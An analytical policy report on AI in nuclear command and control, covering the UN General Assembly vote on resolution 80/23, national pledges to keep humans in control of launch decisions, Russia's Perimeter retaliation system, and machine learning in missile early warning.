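Two of the states that had refused to support the resolution soon made public commitments resembling those that paragraph 2 urges. India made its promise in Geneva in February 2026, and Russia made its first known nuclear pledge in its national report to the NPT Review Conference that spring. Neither statement explains how the government carries out its promise. The timing does not show that the resolution caused them, because India had already stated its position when it explained its abstention, and Russia was reporting to a conference at which all five NPT nuclear-weapon states were under pressure to show restraint.

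That conference was also the first large meeting where treaty parties could have developed the common understandings that paragraph 3 calls for. It ended without an agreed text because of disputes that had little to do with AI. The treaty's members therefore adopted no shared language on human control of nuclear command, and the nuclear-armed states that made or repeated the pledge in their national reports did so separately.

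The Assembly gave the Geneva exchanges on military AI a broader mandate, asking governments to share their views on opportunities and challenges, existing and emerging proposals for rules, and next steps. This breadth might suit Pakistan, which wants to discuss risks outside NC3, and it partly meets Russia's objection to treating nuclear AI in isolation, though Russia voted against holding the exchanges. But nuclear command can easily be overlooked among so many subjects, as it was in A Coruña.

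In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (April 2026), the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described the resolution as a cautious move toward reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The NATO members without their own nuclear weapons abstained as a bloc, so the vote did not split exactly along that line. These governments would probably be the easiest to win over with a revised text. Several of them had endorsed the narrower Seoul wording, and Belgium and Canada had already voted to continue the discussion.

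Supporters had also told Mexico what they wanted from a later version. Switzerland asked for more concrete follow-up and a better account of human control in the nuclear field, while Australia encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states. Iran hoped that a later text would reflect its own proposals, and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks already real. Mexico could not easily satisfy all of them. A text covering only the launch decision would be easier for the nuclear-armed states to accept, but it would give up the human control over warning and communications that distinguishes the resolution from most of those states' own promises.

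## Why this limit on AI won wide agreement

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But only 118 countries voted for UN resolution 80/23, far fewer than supported other UN texts on military AI that year. Whether this is the most widely accepted limit on AI therefore depends on whether we measure agreement among nuclear-armed states or among all countries.

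### Two ways to count

Fewer nuclear-armed states support other proposed limits on military AI. Four endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, and at most five supported the UN's general resolution on military AI in 2025. In the General Assembly as a whole, the other limits put to a vote had more support than human control over nuclear launch decisions. The table uses the United Nations record of December 1, 2025, when the Assembly voted on three texts about AI and weapons.

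| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states that did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | All nine |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea (against); China (abstained) |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea (against) |

The previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons also passed by a wide margin, 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

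However, the 164 countries voted only to encourage more discussion and to ask the parties to a UN weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations." This did not limit any weapon, so a government could vote for it while building autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/23 went further by demanding human control outright.

UN votes also count every country equally, and 184 of the 193 members have no nuclear weapons to control. Their votes mostly show what they want from the other nine. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

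Apart from human control over nuclear launch decisions, no specific limit on military AI seems to have drawn promises from so many of the states that would have to observe it. The promises on nuclear launch are mostly separate, however, and differ in wording. A possible rival is the text on autonomous weapons that nearly 130 countries adopted by consensus in September 2026, a first step toward treaty talks according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But those countries still disagree about whether it sets any standard.

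### A promise that costs little

The simplest explanation is that the pledge forbids nothing that states say they plan to do. If so, states with no plans to automate a launch would pledge readily, while states that rely on automation would pledge late, in vague terms or not at all. Both groups would resist related limits that restrict actual programs.

The United States had little reason to resist this limit. Chris McGuire, who proposed the American pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, says on ChinaTalk that having the president make the first decision has a "relatively minimal cost." The president would face a few very stressful minutes, but the command system is built for that and has backups in case an attack kills the leadership. In 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon spokesperson said that nobody was considering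 a policy of letting AI make launch decisions. Scharre and Depp say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

McGuire also remembers that, while working for the AI commission and the White House, he and his colleagues asked what else, besides the decision to use nuclear weapons, should definitely stay under human control. They found no clear answer. Defense officials were uncomfortable setting other limits because they expected automation to bring military dominance. This is the best evidence that the nuclear limit won agreement because it required little sacrifice, since the department gave up nothing by accepting it but was wary of limits that might take away an advantage.

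Russia and North Korea also fit this pattern. Russia, which has a semi-automatic retaliation system, committed to human control late and in loose terms. North Korea, whose law provides for an automatic strike, has made no such commitment. Neither has Israel, but its silence about its whole arsenal is a better explanation than any plan to use AI.

China is the exception. The Biden administration needed about two years to get a one-sentence statement on the issue from Beijing, even though Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI into its formal launch decisions.

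### Leaders who want to keep the decision

Another explanation is that leaders do not want to share the power to launch with anyone, including a machine. If so, promises of human control should mainly cover the leader's own decision, and the most centralized governments should be the most willing to make them.

The first prediction is partly right. India's promise and the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. India had already described its command system in a 2003 official document, which Saalman summarizes. A Political Council chaired by the prime minister is "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons," so promising that humans will decide does not change who holds power. The American pledge is harder to explain this way because it also requires people to carry out the order, and a leader who cared only about his own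 authority might prefer a machine that could not disobey him.

The second prediction fits the evidence less well. According to a study that Saalman cites, Chinese nuclear orders would most likely go from the central military leadership in Beijing to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. Such control is highly centralized, yet China was slow to make any promise. North Korea's leader can reportedly order a strike alone and has made no promise.

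A leader's wish to keep power can lead him to oppose automating launch decisions or to support it. While alive, he wants nobody else to make the decision. But if he fears that an enemy will try to kill him first, an automatic response could help protect him by making the attempt pointless.

Most governments reserved nuclear launch decisions for people long before the pledge. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, points out on ChinaTalk that the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer and let it run the war "a while ago, really, without AI."

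### The always/never problem

Long before anyone proposed a pledge about AI, engineers and officers were trying to make nuclear weapons always work on a legitimate order and never without one.

They use positive controls, such as protected communications and backup command posts, to make sure that an authorized order gets through, and negative controls, such as locks, codes and the two-person rule, to prevent an unauthorized launch. The "never" side also includes accidents. Vaddi mentions a Titan II missile that exploded in its silo and threw out its warhead. The United States has since moved away from such liquid-fueled missiles and from the more sensitive explosives in its warheads. He says that all the recognized nuclear powers now try to build both kinds of control into their weapons.

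Software that could start a launch without an order from a person would, almost by definition, fail on the "never" side. People trained in this tradition didn't need a theory of AI to reject it. This may be why Pentagon officials found McGuire's proposal odd in 2021. It probably sounded to them like a promise not to do something their system already existed to prevent.

The "always" side, however, can favor a machine. If an attack killed a country's leaders and left nobody to give an order, an automatic system would still retaliate, while a strict rule of human control might leave the weapons unused. But if sensors falsely reported such an attack, the automatic system would start a nuclear war that the human rule might prevent. Which arrangement looks safer to a government depends on which failure it fears more.

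If this explanation is right, states that expect their leaders to survive and their crews to obey should make firmer promises than states that do not. Britain, France and the United States, which all keep missile submarines at sea, promised first. McGuire thinks Russia automated because it does not trust its people to use the weapons and has a less professional military, whereas American commanders expect their crews to follow a launch order. He is describing a rival's motives and gives no evidence for them, but the order of the promises is consistent with his view.

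India complicates the prediction. Its policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has good reason to fear losing its leaders in an enemy's opening strike. Its 2003 document addresses this risk by providing for alternative chains of command for retaliation, which puts more people in line to decide. Fear of losing its leaders can therefore lead a state to add human successors as well as to automate the decision.

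The always/never problem explains well why the limit falls at a launch that no human has ordered. It is much less help in explaining why the promises began only in 2022, since the problem is as old as the weapons.

### Fear, small numbers and vague words

Anyone can picture the extreme harm of a nuclear war started by a computer. Vaddi brings up *WarGames* and *Terminator 2*, and McGuire says that a risk few officials took seriously five years earlier is now one that "everyone thinks about daily." But fear alone does not seem to explain the agreement, because it should also have made states willing to take other steps against accidental nuclear war, and they have mostly not done so. The United States, for example, keeps the option of launching on warning, even though a human misled by a false alarm could destroy just as much as a computer.

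The films also came out in 1983 and 1991, decades before any government made the pledge. Autonomous conventional weapons are frightening too. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that campaigners warn of an approaching "Oppenheimer moment," but governments have not banned these weapons. Fear seems to get a subject discussed without determining what governments will accept.

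The small number of nuclear-armed states partly explains the wide agreement, mostly because promises from only seven states make a large majority of the nine. Small numbers do not seem to have made bargaining easier, since the nine have not produced a common text, and no more than four of them support any one text on launch decisions. A rule on autonomous weapons would have to cover many more users. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes the growing use of these weapons in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran, and in civil wars in Africa.

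Vague wording clearly helped. If vagueness matters, states should drop out as a text becomes more precise or intrusive, and China did accept the Lima sentence but not resolution 80/23. Russia objected to shared definitions of human control, then promised a "decisive" human role without defining it. But vagueness only makes agreement easier and doesn't give states a reason to want it. China could have accepted a vague sentence in 2022, and the United States chose a longer and more demanding sentence for itself than it needed to satisfy anyone else.

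### China's hesitation and Russia's separate course

China had accepted the general principle by December 2021, ten months before the United States published its pledge. A Chinese position paper at the United Nations that month argued that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that humans must be able to suspend them at any time. China did not join a statement that named nuclear weapons until November 2024.

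This suggests that the obstacle to agreement was not a wish to keep the option of automating launch decisions. Chinese officials had been resisting nuclear arms talks with Washington, and a joint sentence about launch decisions could have looked like the start of such talks. Saalman traces the Lima sentence to the two governments' talks on AI in May 2024. China may have found it easier to accept a nuclear commitment that came out of talks on AI than one that came out of arms control, although neither government has explained the change.

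China could accept the sentence because it gave up little by agreeing, but it may also have seen little to gain. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarizes, described Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would use AI to find their mobile missile launchers and weaken their ability to retaliate. An American promise that a human will make the launch decision does not address that concern.

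Russia made its promise alone, in a national report. It promised a "decisive" human role, which leaves room for the automation Russia already has. This wording fits the explanation that states accepted the limit because it required little change from them. But that does not fully explain why Russia made the promise, since it could have stayed silent. It may have wanted to look responsible to the other members of the Nonproliferation Treaty, who were about to review its conduct.

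### Autonomous conventional weapons

If states agreed to the nuclear pledge largely because it required them to give up little, then armies should be less willing to accept a limit that would deprive them of something useful. The votes on autonomous weapons mostly fit this prediction. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against even a text that asked for more talks, and China abstained.

McGuire says the United States has opposed bans on fully autonomous weapons and offered its allies other frameworks because refusing all such weapons is "probably not a militarily viable posture." He says that even Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, argued only that the technology was not ready yet. Vaddi adds that governments prefer to fight with drones and other conventional weapons because the consequences of nuclear use are so terrible. Drones with more autonomy could therefore help a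 government throughout a war, while an automatic nuclear launch would be useful only in a catastrophe that every government hopes to avoid.

The Geneva talks went much as this would predict. In November 2026, Deen reports, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions." Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they instead agreed to talk for two more years, in a text softened by Russian opposition. The subject had won 164 votes a year earlier but still had no firm limit. The "dead end" in Deen's headline is too strong, since the talks continue.

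The pattern has exceptions. Britain and France have advanced arms industries but did not oppose the 2025 resolution or abstain on it. Belarus and Burundi voted against it, though neither is a leading builder of autonomous weapons.

### Whether a cheap promise can bind

A skeptic can conclude that the agreement is wide because it requires almost nothing. States gave up an option they did not want, so their promises are weak evidence of what they would do if human control became a real disadvantage. The vote on resolution 80/23 supports this view, because the same states refused a text that asked them to report on their commitments. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) calls that refusal unsurprising. On this view, the pledge is also a poor model for other limits on AI, most of which would require someone to give up something they want.

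A rule that requires states to give up nothing when they adopt it can still restrain them later. Once it is official policy, officials who want to automate a launch must first get the policy changed and then defend the change to Congress and allies. The American pledge has survived the transition from the Biden administration to one much less friendly to AI regulation. This is encouraging but not a real test, because nobody in the Pentagon is publicly known to want automated launches.

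Other countries can also cite the pledge. When the parties to the ban treaty called for human control in December 2026, they were asking most of the absent governments to keep a promise those governments had already made. Mennesson and Harjani similarly value resolution 80/23 as a basis for further discussion, though no nuclear-armed state voted to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda.

Governments may well give up more by keeping the promise as AI improves. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, says he would already choose a self-driving taxi over an average human driver, and he expects AI to outperform people at much intelligence and targeting work within five to ten years. A government that came to believe this might see the human as the weakest part of its command system. McGuire defends the pledge on the grounds that it avoids a grave risk and gives up little, so he or his successors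 would have to make the argument again if it gave up more. A government could also abandon the promise without renouncing it in public. China went back to its broader wording about "relevant weapons systems" within about a year of Lima, without withdrawing anything.

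## Russia's Perimeter system

Russia said in 2026 that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. It also has Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built so that surviving missiles could launch even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter went on duty in 1985 and, of the working systems described in public, comes closest to a machine that retaliates by itself. How much it can do without people depends largely on the role of a few officers in a bunker, which people who know the system well have described differently.

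### How the system works

Soviet planners in the 1970s feared that a sudden American strike would kill the leadership and cut its links to the missile forces before anyone could order retaliation. Their response had two parts, and people use the name "Dead Hand" for both. Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, distinguishes them in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026). One is a set of rules that allows a reserve command post to order a launch without the leaders. The other is Perimeter itself, one of several channels for delivering such an order.

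The process starts when the leader issues a "preliminary command." This connects the links of the command system so that they can carry a launch order, but it doesn't launch anything. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book, the leader can issue it after a warning of attack or earlier in a crisis. At that point, he would probably also authorize the command posts to retaliate without him.

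Detectors then monitor the country's territory for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions. Meanwhile, equipment at the command post checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. As long as it can, the decision stays with them. The command post can order a launch with its own codes if the leader has given his authorization, the detectors have recorded explosions and contact is lost.

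Command rockets can carry this order when other channels have failed. They have radio transmitters instead of warheads, and they broadcast the launch order and authorization codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Surviving missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their crews. Later versions also transmit to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

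According to the same chapter, the command system guards against a first strike by requiring a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system before it can send a launch order. If no attack were under way, the leader and the defense minister would have to order staff to generate that signal by hand, so the military could prevent a leader from starting a nuclear war alone.

Much of this account is second-hand. Podvig warns that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and his chapter relies mainly on the American analyst Bruce Blair and the retired Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich. Podvig's agreement with them is therefore not independent confirmation.

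### How much the crew decides

Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, made the system public in 1993. The Independent reported his claim that a coded instruction from the Kremlin would activate a bunker south of Moscow, after which sensors would set off the command rockets automatically. Other specialists thought this unlikely but possible. Khodorkovsky (2026) writes in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that Blair's source was Yarynich, who later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision.

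Yarynich knew Perimeter firsthand. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that his superiors assigned him to perfect a troubled, "partially automatic" system, which became Perimeter.

In an interview on Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the Dead Hand, describes the crew as three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They had a checklist of three questions: was the system switched on, were the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders dead, and was there evidence of nuclear strikes? If all three answers were yes, they "were empowered to launch the retaliation."

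Thompson (2009) also interviewed Yarynich for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Thompson writes that launch authority would bypass the normal chain of command and pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later summarized the article as leaving the decision to "a single man," which looks more like a simplification than new evidence about the size of the crew.

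Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a much more automatic system. He told an American interviewer in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button." Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he answered that the system was switched off and for use only in a crisis. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes the conversation.

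Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so his account should be taken seriously. But the published record is a summary based on notes from a conversation of about an hour, and he may have described what the equipment could do without mentioning the officers who would operate it. Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party defense official who took part in the conversation, gave a similar account in an interview summarized in *dead hand revealed* (2010). In his version, the leaders unblock a "no-fire mechanism", and the sensors can then trigger a launch without further human action.

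Sources disagree even about whether Perimeter has sensors. Russian Defense Policy, a blog, notes that General Yesin discussed the Dead Hand without describing any sensors, and that others say the designers considered them but never built them into Perimeter. The sensors might have belonged to the wider command system instead, which would fit Podvig's distinction between the rules for retaliation and the rockets that deliver the order.

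If officers make the decision, it is unclear whether they can refuse to launch. The word "empowered" suggests that they can, but their standing orders might require them to launch once all the conditions are met. An officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little that an automatic switch could not, and Podvig questions whether the difference between a person and a machine matters much in that case.

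An episode in Yarynich's book suggests that human judgment can make a difference. The missile forces' command center once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. A crew in the Perimeter bunker would find it harder to suspect an error, because its instruments would indicate explosions and there would be nobody left to call.

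### The automatic version that planners rejected

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter that could launch without a crew's decision. The leader would have activated it at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would have launched automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. This would have put the leader on the loop rather than in it. According to Podvig, planners rejected this version because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had started. Hoffman also says the Soviets drew up plans for a system without the men in the bunker but decided it was too risky.

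Some officials still wanted an automatic system. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's military industry department, complained in an internal document that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" was not getting enough attention. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the enemy they had done so. Podvig published an extract in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on his website. Belyakov's document is the best evidence that the Soviet Union did not run an automatic system, because he was writing at the time for colleagues who knew the facts and is unlikely to have asked for a system that had entered service that year.

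Podvig's position has shifted slightly. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response,'" but in 2026 he writes that it was already capable of operating automatically in the 1980s. The two statements are compatible if the equipment could work automatically but the Soviet military chose not to use it that way. That would also explain much of what Korobushin said.

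### What is known about Perimeter today

In September 2026 three media organizations published evidence of a large construction project at Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian procurement documents. They show that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable for the site.

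These documents are good evidence of construction, but not of who or what orders a launch. The evidence for that comes from Russian officers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) lists three of their publications. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty at Object 1335. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike."

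Khalin helped develop the original Perimeter system and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He says the system can operate in two distinct modes, "automated" and "automatic". According to Khodorkovsky, a former oil magnate and exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin, a person makes the final decision in automated mode, while in automatic mode the launch can proceed without a final human decision once the leadership has activated the system and the programmed conditions are met. Khodorkovsky presents the automatic mode as a product of the modernization.

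Podvig disagrees. He also rejects the claim that Russia "reactivated" the system, because nobody had ever switched it off. A poster with the history of the military unit at Object 1335 supports him on this. It gives 1982 as the start of construction and describes the work as continuing to the present. Podvig accepts that the recent upgrade was significant but sees no sign that it changed how Russian nuclear command works.

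The claim that Perimeter has an automatic mode rests mainly on the testimony of one well-placed retired general. His testimony is stronger than rumor, but it is evidence only that the mode exists. No public evidence shows that Russia has ever used it or plans to.

Official statements add little. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin told officials that year to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today." In September 2026 the Russian government's newspaper reported the modernization of Perimeter, but the article (Yesina, 2026) attributes the finding to the foreign journalists. In December *Insurance against apocalypse*, published by the Belarusian state outlet SB News, dismissed the investigation as propaganda but called Perimeter's existence "a confirmed fact."

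Russians also invoke the system as a threat. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, mentioned the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025, and Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two submarines to move. After the 2026 investigation, the military commentator Mikhail Khodaryonok told the state broadcaster Vesti that an enemy who paralyzed Russia's leadership would never escape retaliation, because Perimeter would set the nuclear forces in motion (Tyulyubayeva 2026). Such remarks are poor evidence about the system's design because they are meant to make retaliation sound certain, and mentioning an officer who might hesitate would weaken the message.

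None of these accounts mentions machine learning, and fixed rules could handle the conditions they describe, even in Khalin's automatic mode. Russia may have added newer software to the sensors during the upgrade, but that is a guess.

### Whether Perimeter is compatible with the pledge

A promise about human control should not be limited to AI, because Perimeter, a 1980s system of sensors and switches, could start a nuclear strike without machine learning. The table compares the main wordings of the pledge with two versions of Perimeter. In the first, the leader authorizes officers to launch, and they decide whether to do it. In the second, which matches Khalin's automatic mode, the leader activates the system and its sensors trigger the launch without a further human decision.

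| Wording | Officers order the launch | Sensors trigger the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the decision (US–China, India) | Compatible | Compatible only if activation counts as the decision |
| In the loop for informing and executing (US) | Doubtful, because silo missiles launch without their crews | Incompatible |
| Political control (UK) | Probably incompatible, because no politician is in control at the end | Incompatible |
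| Positive human actions (US law) | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Decisive involvement and judgment (Russia) | Compatible if the officers can refuse | Unclear |
| Meaningful human control (Pakistan) | Depends on what the officers know and whether they can refuse | Incompatible |

The first version resembles a restrictive form of pre-delegation, because the officers receive authority only after the leader has activated the system and contact has been lost.

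This version is fairly easy to reconcile with Russia's 2026 statement. The president would still have made the decision by conditionally authorizing retaliation in advance, and the officers would judge whether the conditions had been met.

The automatic version is harder to reconcile with the statement. Russia could argue that the president's activation is the decisive human judgment, since nothing would happen without it. But he might activate the system hours before an attack, or in a crisis that never led to one, so he would be judging only the possibility of an attack. The statement also calls human involvement "an absolute constant," which hardly describes a launch that no living person has ordered. A reading loose enough to allow this version would also allow almost any machine that a president had switched on.

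Either version of Perimeter would be hard to reconcile with a promise like the American one about ending nuclear use. The system is designed to act when the leaders are dead, so there might be nobody left with the authority to call off the strike.

### Waiting instead of launching on warning

The best argument for Perimeter is that it gives leaders a reason to wait. After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and the first impact. A leader who expected to lose his ability to retaliate would be tempted to launch on warning. Thompson writes that with Perimeter, the leader could activate the system and wait. If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, he could switch Perimeter off, and if the attack was real, the system would retaliate even if he was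 dead.

Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, say the purpose of the system was to restrain Soviet leaders, or in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads." This would work even though the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, because only its own leaders had to know about it. But Perimeter could not deter the United States unless the United States knew it existed, which is presumably why Belyakov's proposal included notifying the adversary.

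It is less clear that Soviet leaders would have waited. Korobushin said the main objective was to be able to launch as soon as the other side did. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course about 14 minutes before. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. By his account, leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still launch in time.

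Podvig now writes that riding out an attack had been the main Soviet plan since the early 1970s, although his earlier chapter named launch on warning as the main option. If the chapter and Korobushin are right, Perimeter was a backup in case launch on warning failed, and it may have done less to slow leaders' launch decisions than its supporters believe. None of the accounts gives an example of a leader who held back because of it.

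Perimeter could also start a war by mistake. RAND treats a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear conflict between the United States and Russia. A leader would have to activate the system, contact would have to fail, and the sensors would have to report explosions. This combination is very unlikely in peacetime but more likely in a crisis, because the fighting that led the president to activate Perimeter could also cut his communications. An accidental nuclear explosion on Russian soil might then trigger the sensors.

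Activating Perimeter could be dangerous even if no launch followed. Podvig notes in his chapter that an opponent can interpret a move to high alert as willingness to strike. If American intelligence saw that Russia had prepared its command system to transmit launch orders, Washington would have to decide whether Russia was getting ready to wait or to attack.

### American back-ups

The United States also built ways to send launch orders after losing its main command posts. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board. Crews on such aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground launch centers no longer work. Navy E-6B aircraft later took over this role. From 1967 to 1991 the United States had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a small number of Minuteman missiles that carried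 radio transmitters instead of warheads.

Korobushin told his interviewer that American flying command centers used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and that in 1977 the Soviets developed "a similar but better system." He seems to have confused the aircraft with American rockets that could broadcast a recorded message.

The American rockets broadcast their message to bomber, submarine and missile crews, who then had to act on it, whereas Soviet command rockets could launch silo missiles directly. The American aircraft can also launch missiles without the crews underground, but officers on board have to carry out the launch in their place. Because the American back-ups still rely on people to launch, they are compatible with "positive human actions", unlike an automatic Perimeter.

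The United States is also not known to have a system that launches missiles without an order when sensors detect explosions and communications fail, though some American analysts have proposed one. SB News is therefore only partly right that other nuclear powers have comparable means of striking a last blow, since the American systems are comparable only in how they deliver a launch order.

Podvig thinks the more worrying automation in both countries comes earlier, when computers assess signs of an attack. According to his chapter, the Soviet system could automatically send a warning to the highest levels if it detected enough signs of an attack, without confirmation by officers at the command posts. A false warning could then lead the president to issue the preliminary command, which would remove Perimeter's first safeguard before any officer in the bunker had to make a decision.

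## AI in early warning of nuclear attack

Podvig is more worried about computers that assess signs of attack than about Perimeter. The United States has been developing machine learning for this early assessment, which many pledges of human control do not cover.

### How sensors produce a warning

Warning satellites compare the heat they detect with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. After two US senators investigated a series of false alerts, their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), called the balance between missing launches and picking up too many irrelevant signals "a continuing problem." Radars provide a second check on what the satellites detect.

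At that time, a suspicious signal could lead to three kinds of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts compared their data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began preparing forces to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have threatened North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place, and there had never been a missile attack conference.

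Early-warning crews now have more to sort through. Sodders reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (2023) that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. "Real" presumably means any actual missile, including tests and strikes in regional wars.

### Where machine learning comes in

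Sodders describes a program that learns from logs of past events to tell real tracks from false ones, using dozens of features such as speed and altitude. In a trial with more than 100,000 tracks, its developers found that it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, 240 false alarms would remain for each real event. The Space Force planned to put the program into service in 2025.

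The trial result is good but weaker than it sounds. Sodders does not give the mix of real and false tracks. If the mix matched the usual ratio, the trial contained only about 83 real events, and a program that misses 3.5% of real events on average would have a one in twenty chance of missing none of them.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the program classifies as false. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators," which would mean that some signals never reach a human. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which was developing the software, told C4ISRNET that the program would flag a doubtful track but still show it to a person, who would decide.

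A new ground system called FORGE will process data from old and new warning satellites together, and later from ground radars too. It should support the main US missile warning squadron by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. That article does not mention machine learning, but the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology office, asked for it in September 2026. Its call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for software that merges satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, ideally within two seconds. The alerts should work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or "automated workflows." Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects the project with missile defense, where operators must quickly decide which incoming objects to shoot at.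 The call does not mention nuclear command, but the same data could be used for that too.

Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the technology subordinate to humans. His successor, Admiral Correll, wants to merge data from space sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also expects AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst could.

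The other major powers' pledges do not mention early warning by name. The 2022 joint paper covers it for Britain and France through the word "informing," and Russia's phrase "field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to include it. China's phrase "relevant weapons systems" may not cover it, since a satellite that detects missiles is not obviously a weapon.

China's position may matter most in the coming years. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told Congress in April that China was shifting toward a launch-on-warning posture. If he is right, China will rely more heavily on its sensors, though it has much less experience with false alarms than the United States or Russia.

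### Whether "informing" covers the warning

India's promise and the Lima sentence do not cover AI in early warning, because they apply only to the launch decision itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain that runs from satellites to a confident recommendation to the leader, with no people in between. It argues that the leader would technically still be a human in the loop, but would have no other information to go on.

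On a plain reading, such a chain would still break the American pledge, because "informing" the president includes judging that missiles are on the way.

The pledge less clearly covers software that dismisses signals. Such software dismisses thousands of signals a month, and each dismissal is trivial unless the signal was a real missile. The pledge also does not specify what the person in the loop must be able to see. An officer who approves a single on-screen picture, combined from several sensors, is in the loop but may have no way to tell that the picture is wrong. During the Cold War, people usually caught false alarms by checking a source other than the system that raised them.

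### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens in the US warning system showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer at NORAD. Staff checked with the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. Officers doubted the warning from the start, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. According to the Archive's summary, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway." That is hard to reconcile with Hart and Goldwater's record, in which the alarm went no further than a threat assessment conference.

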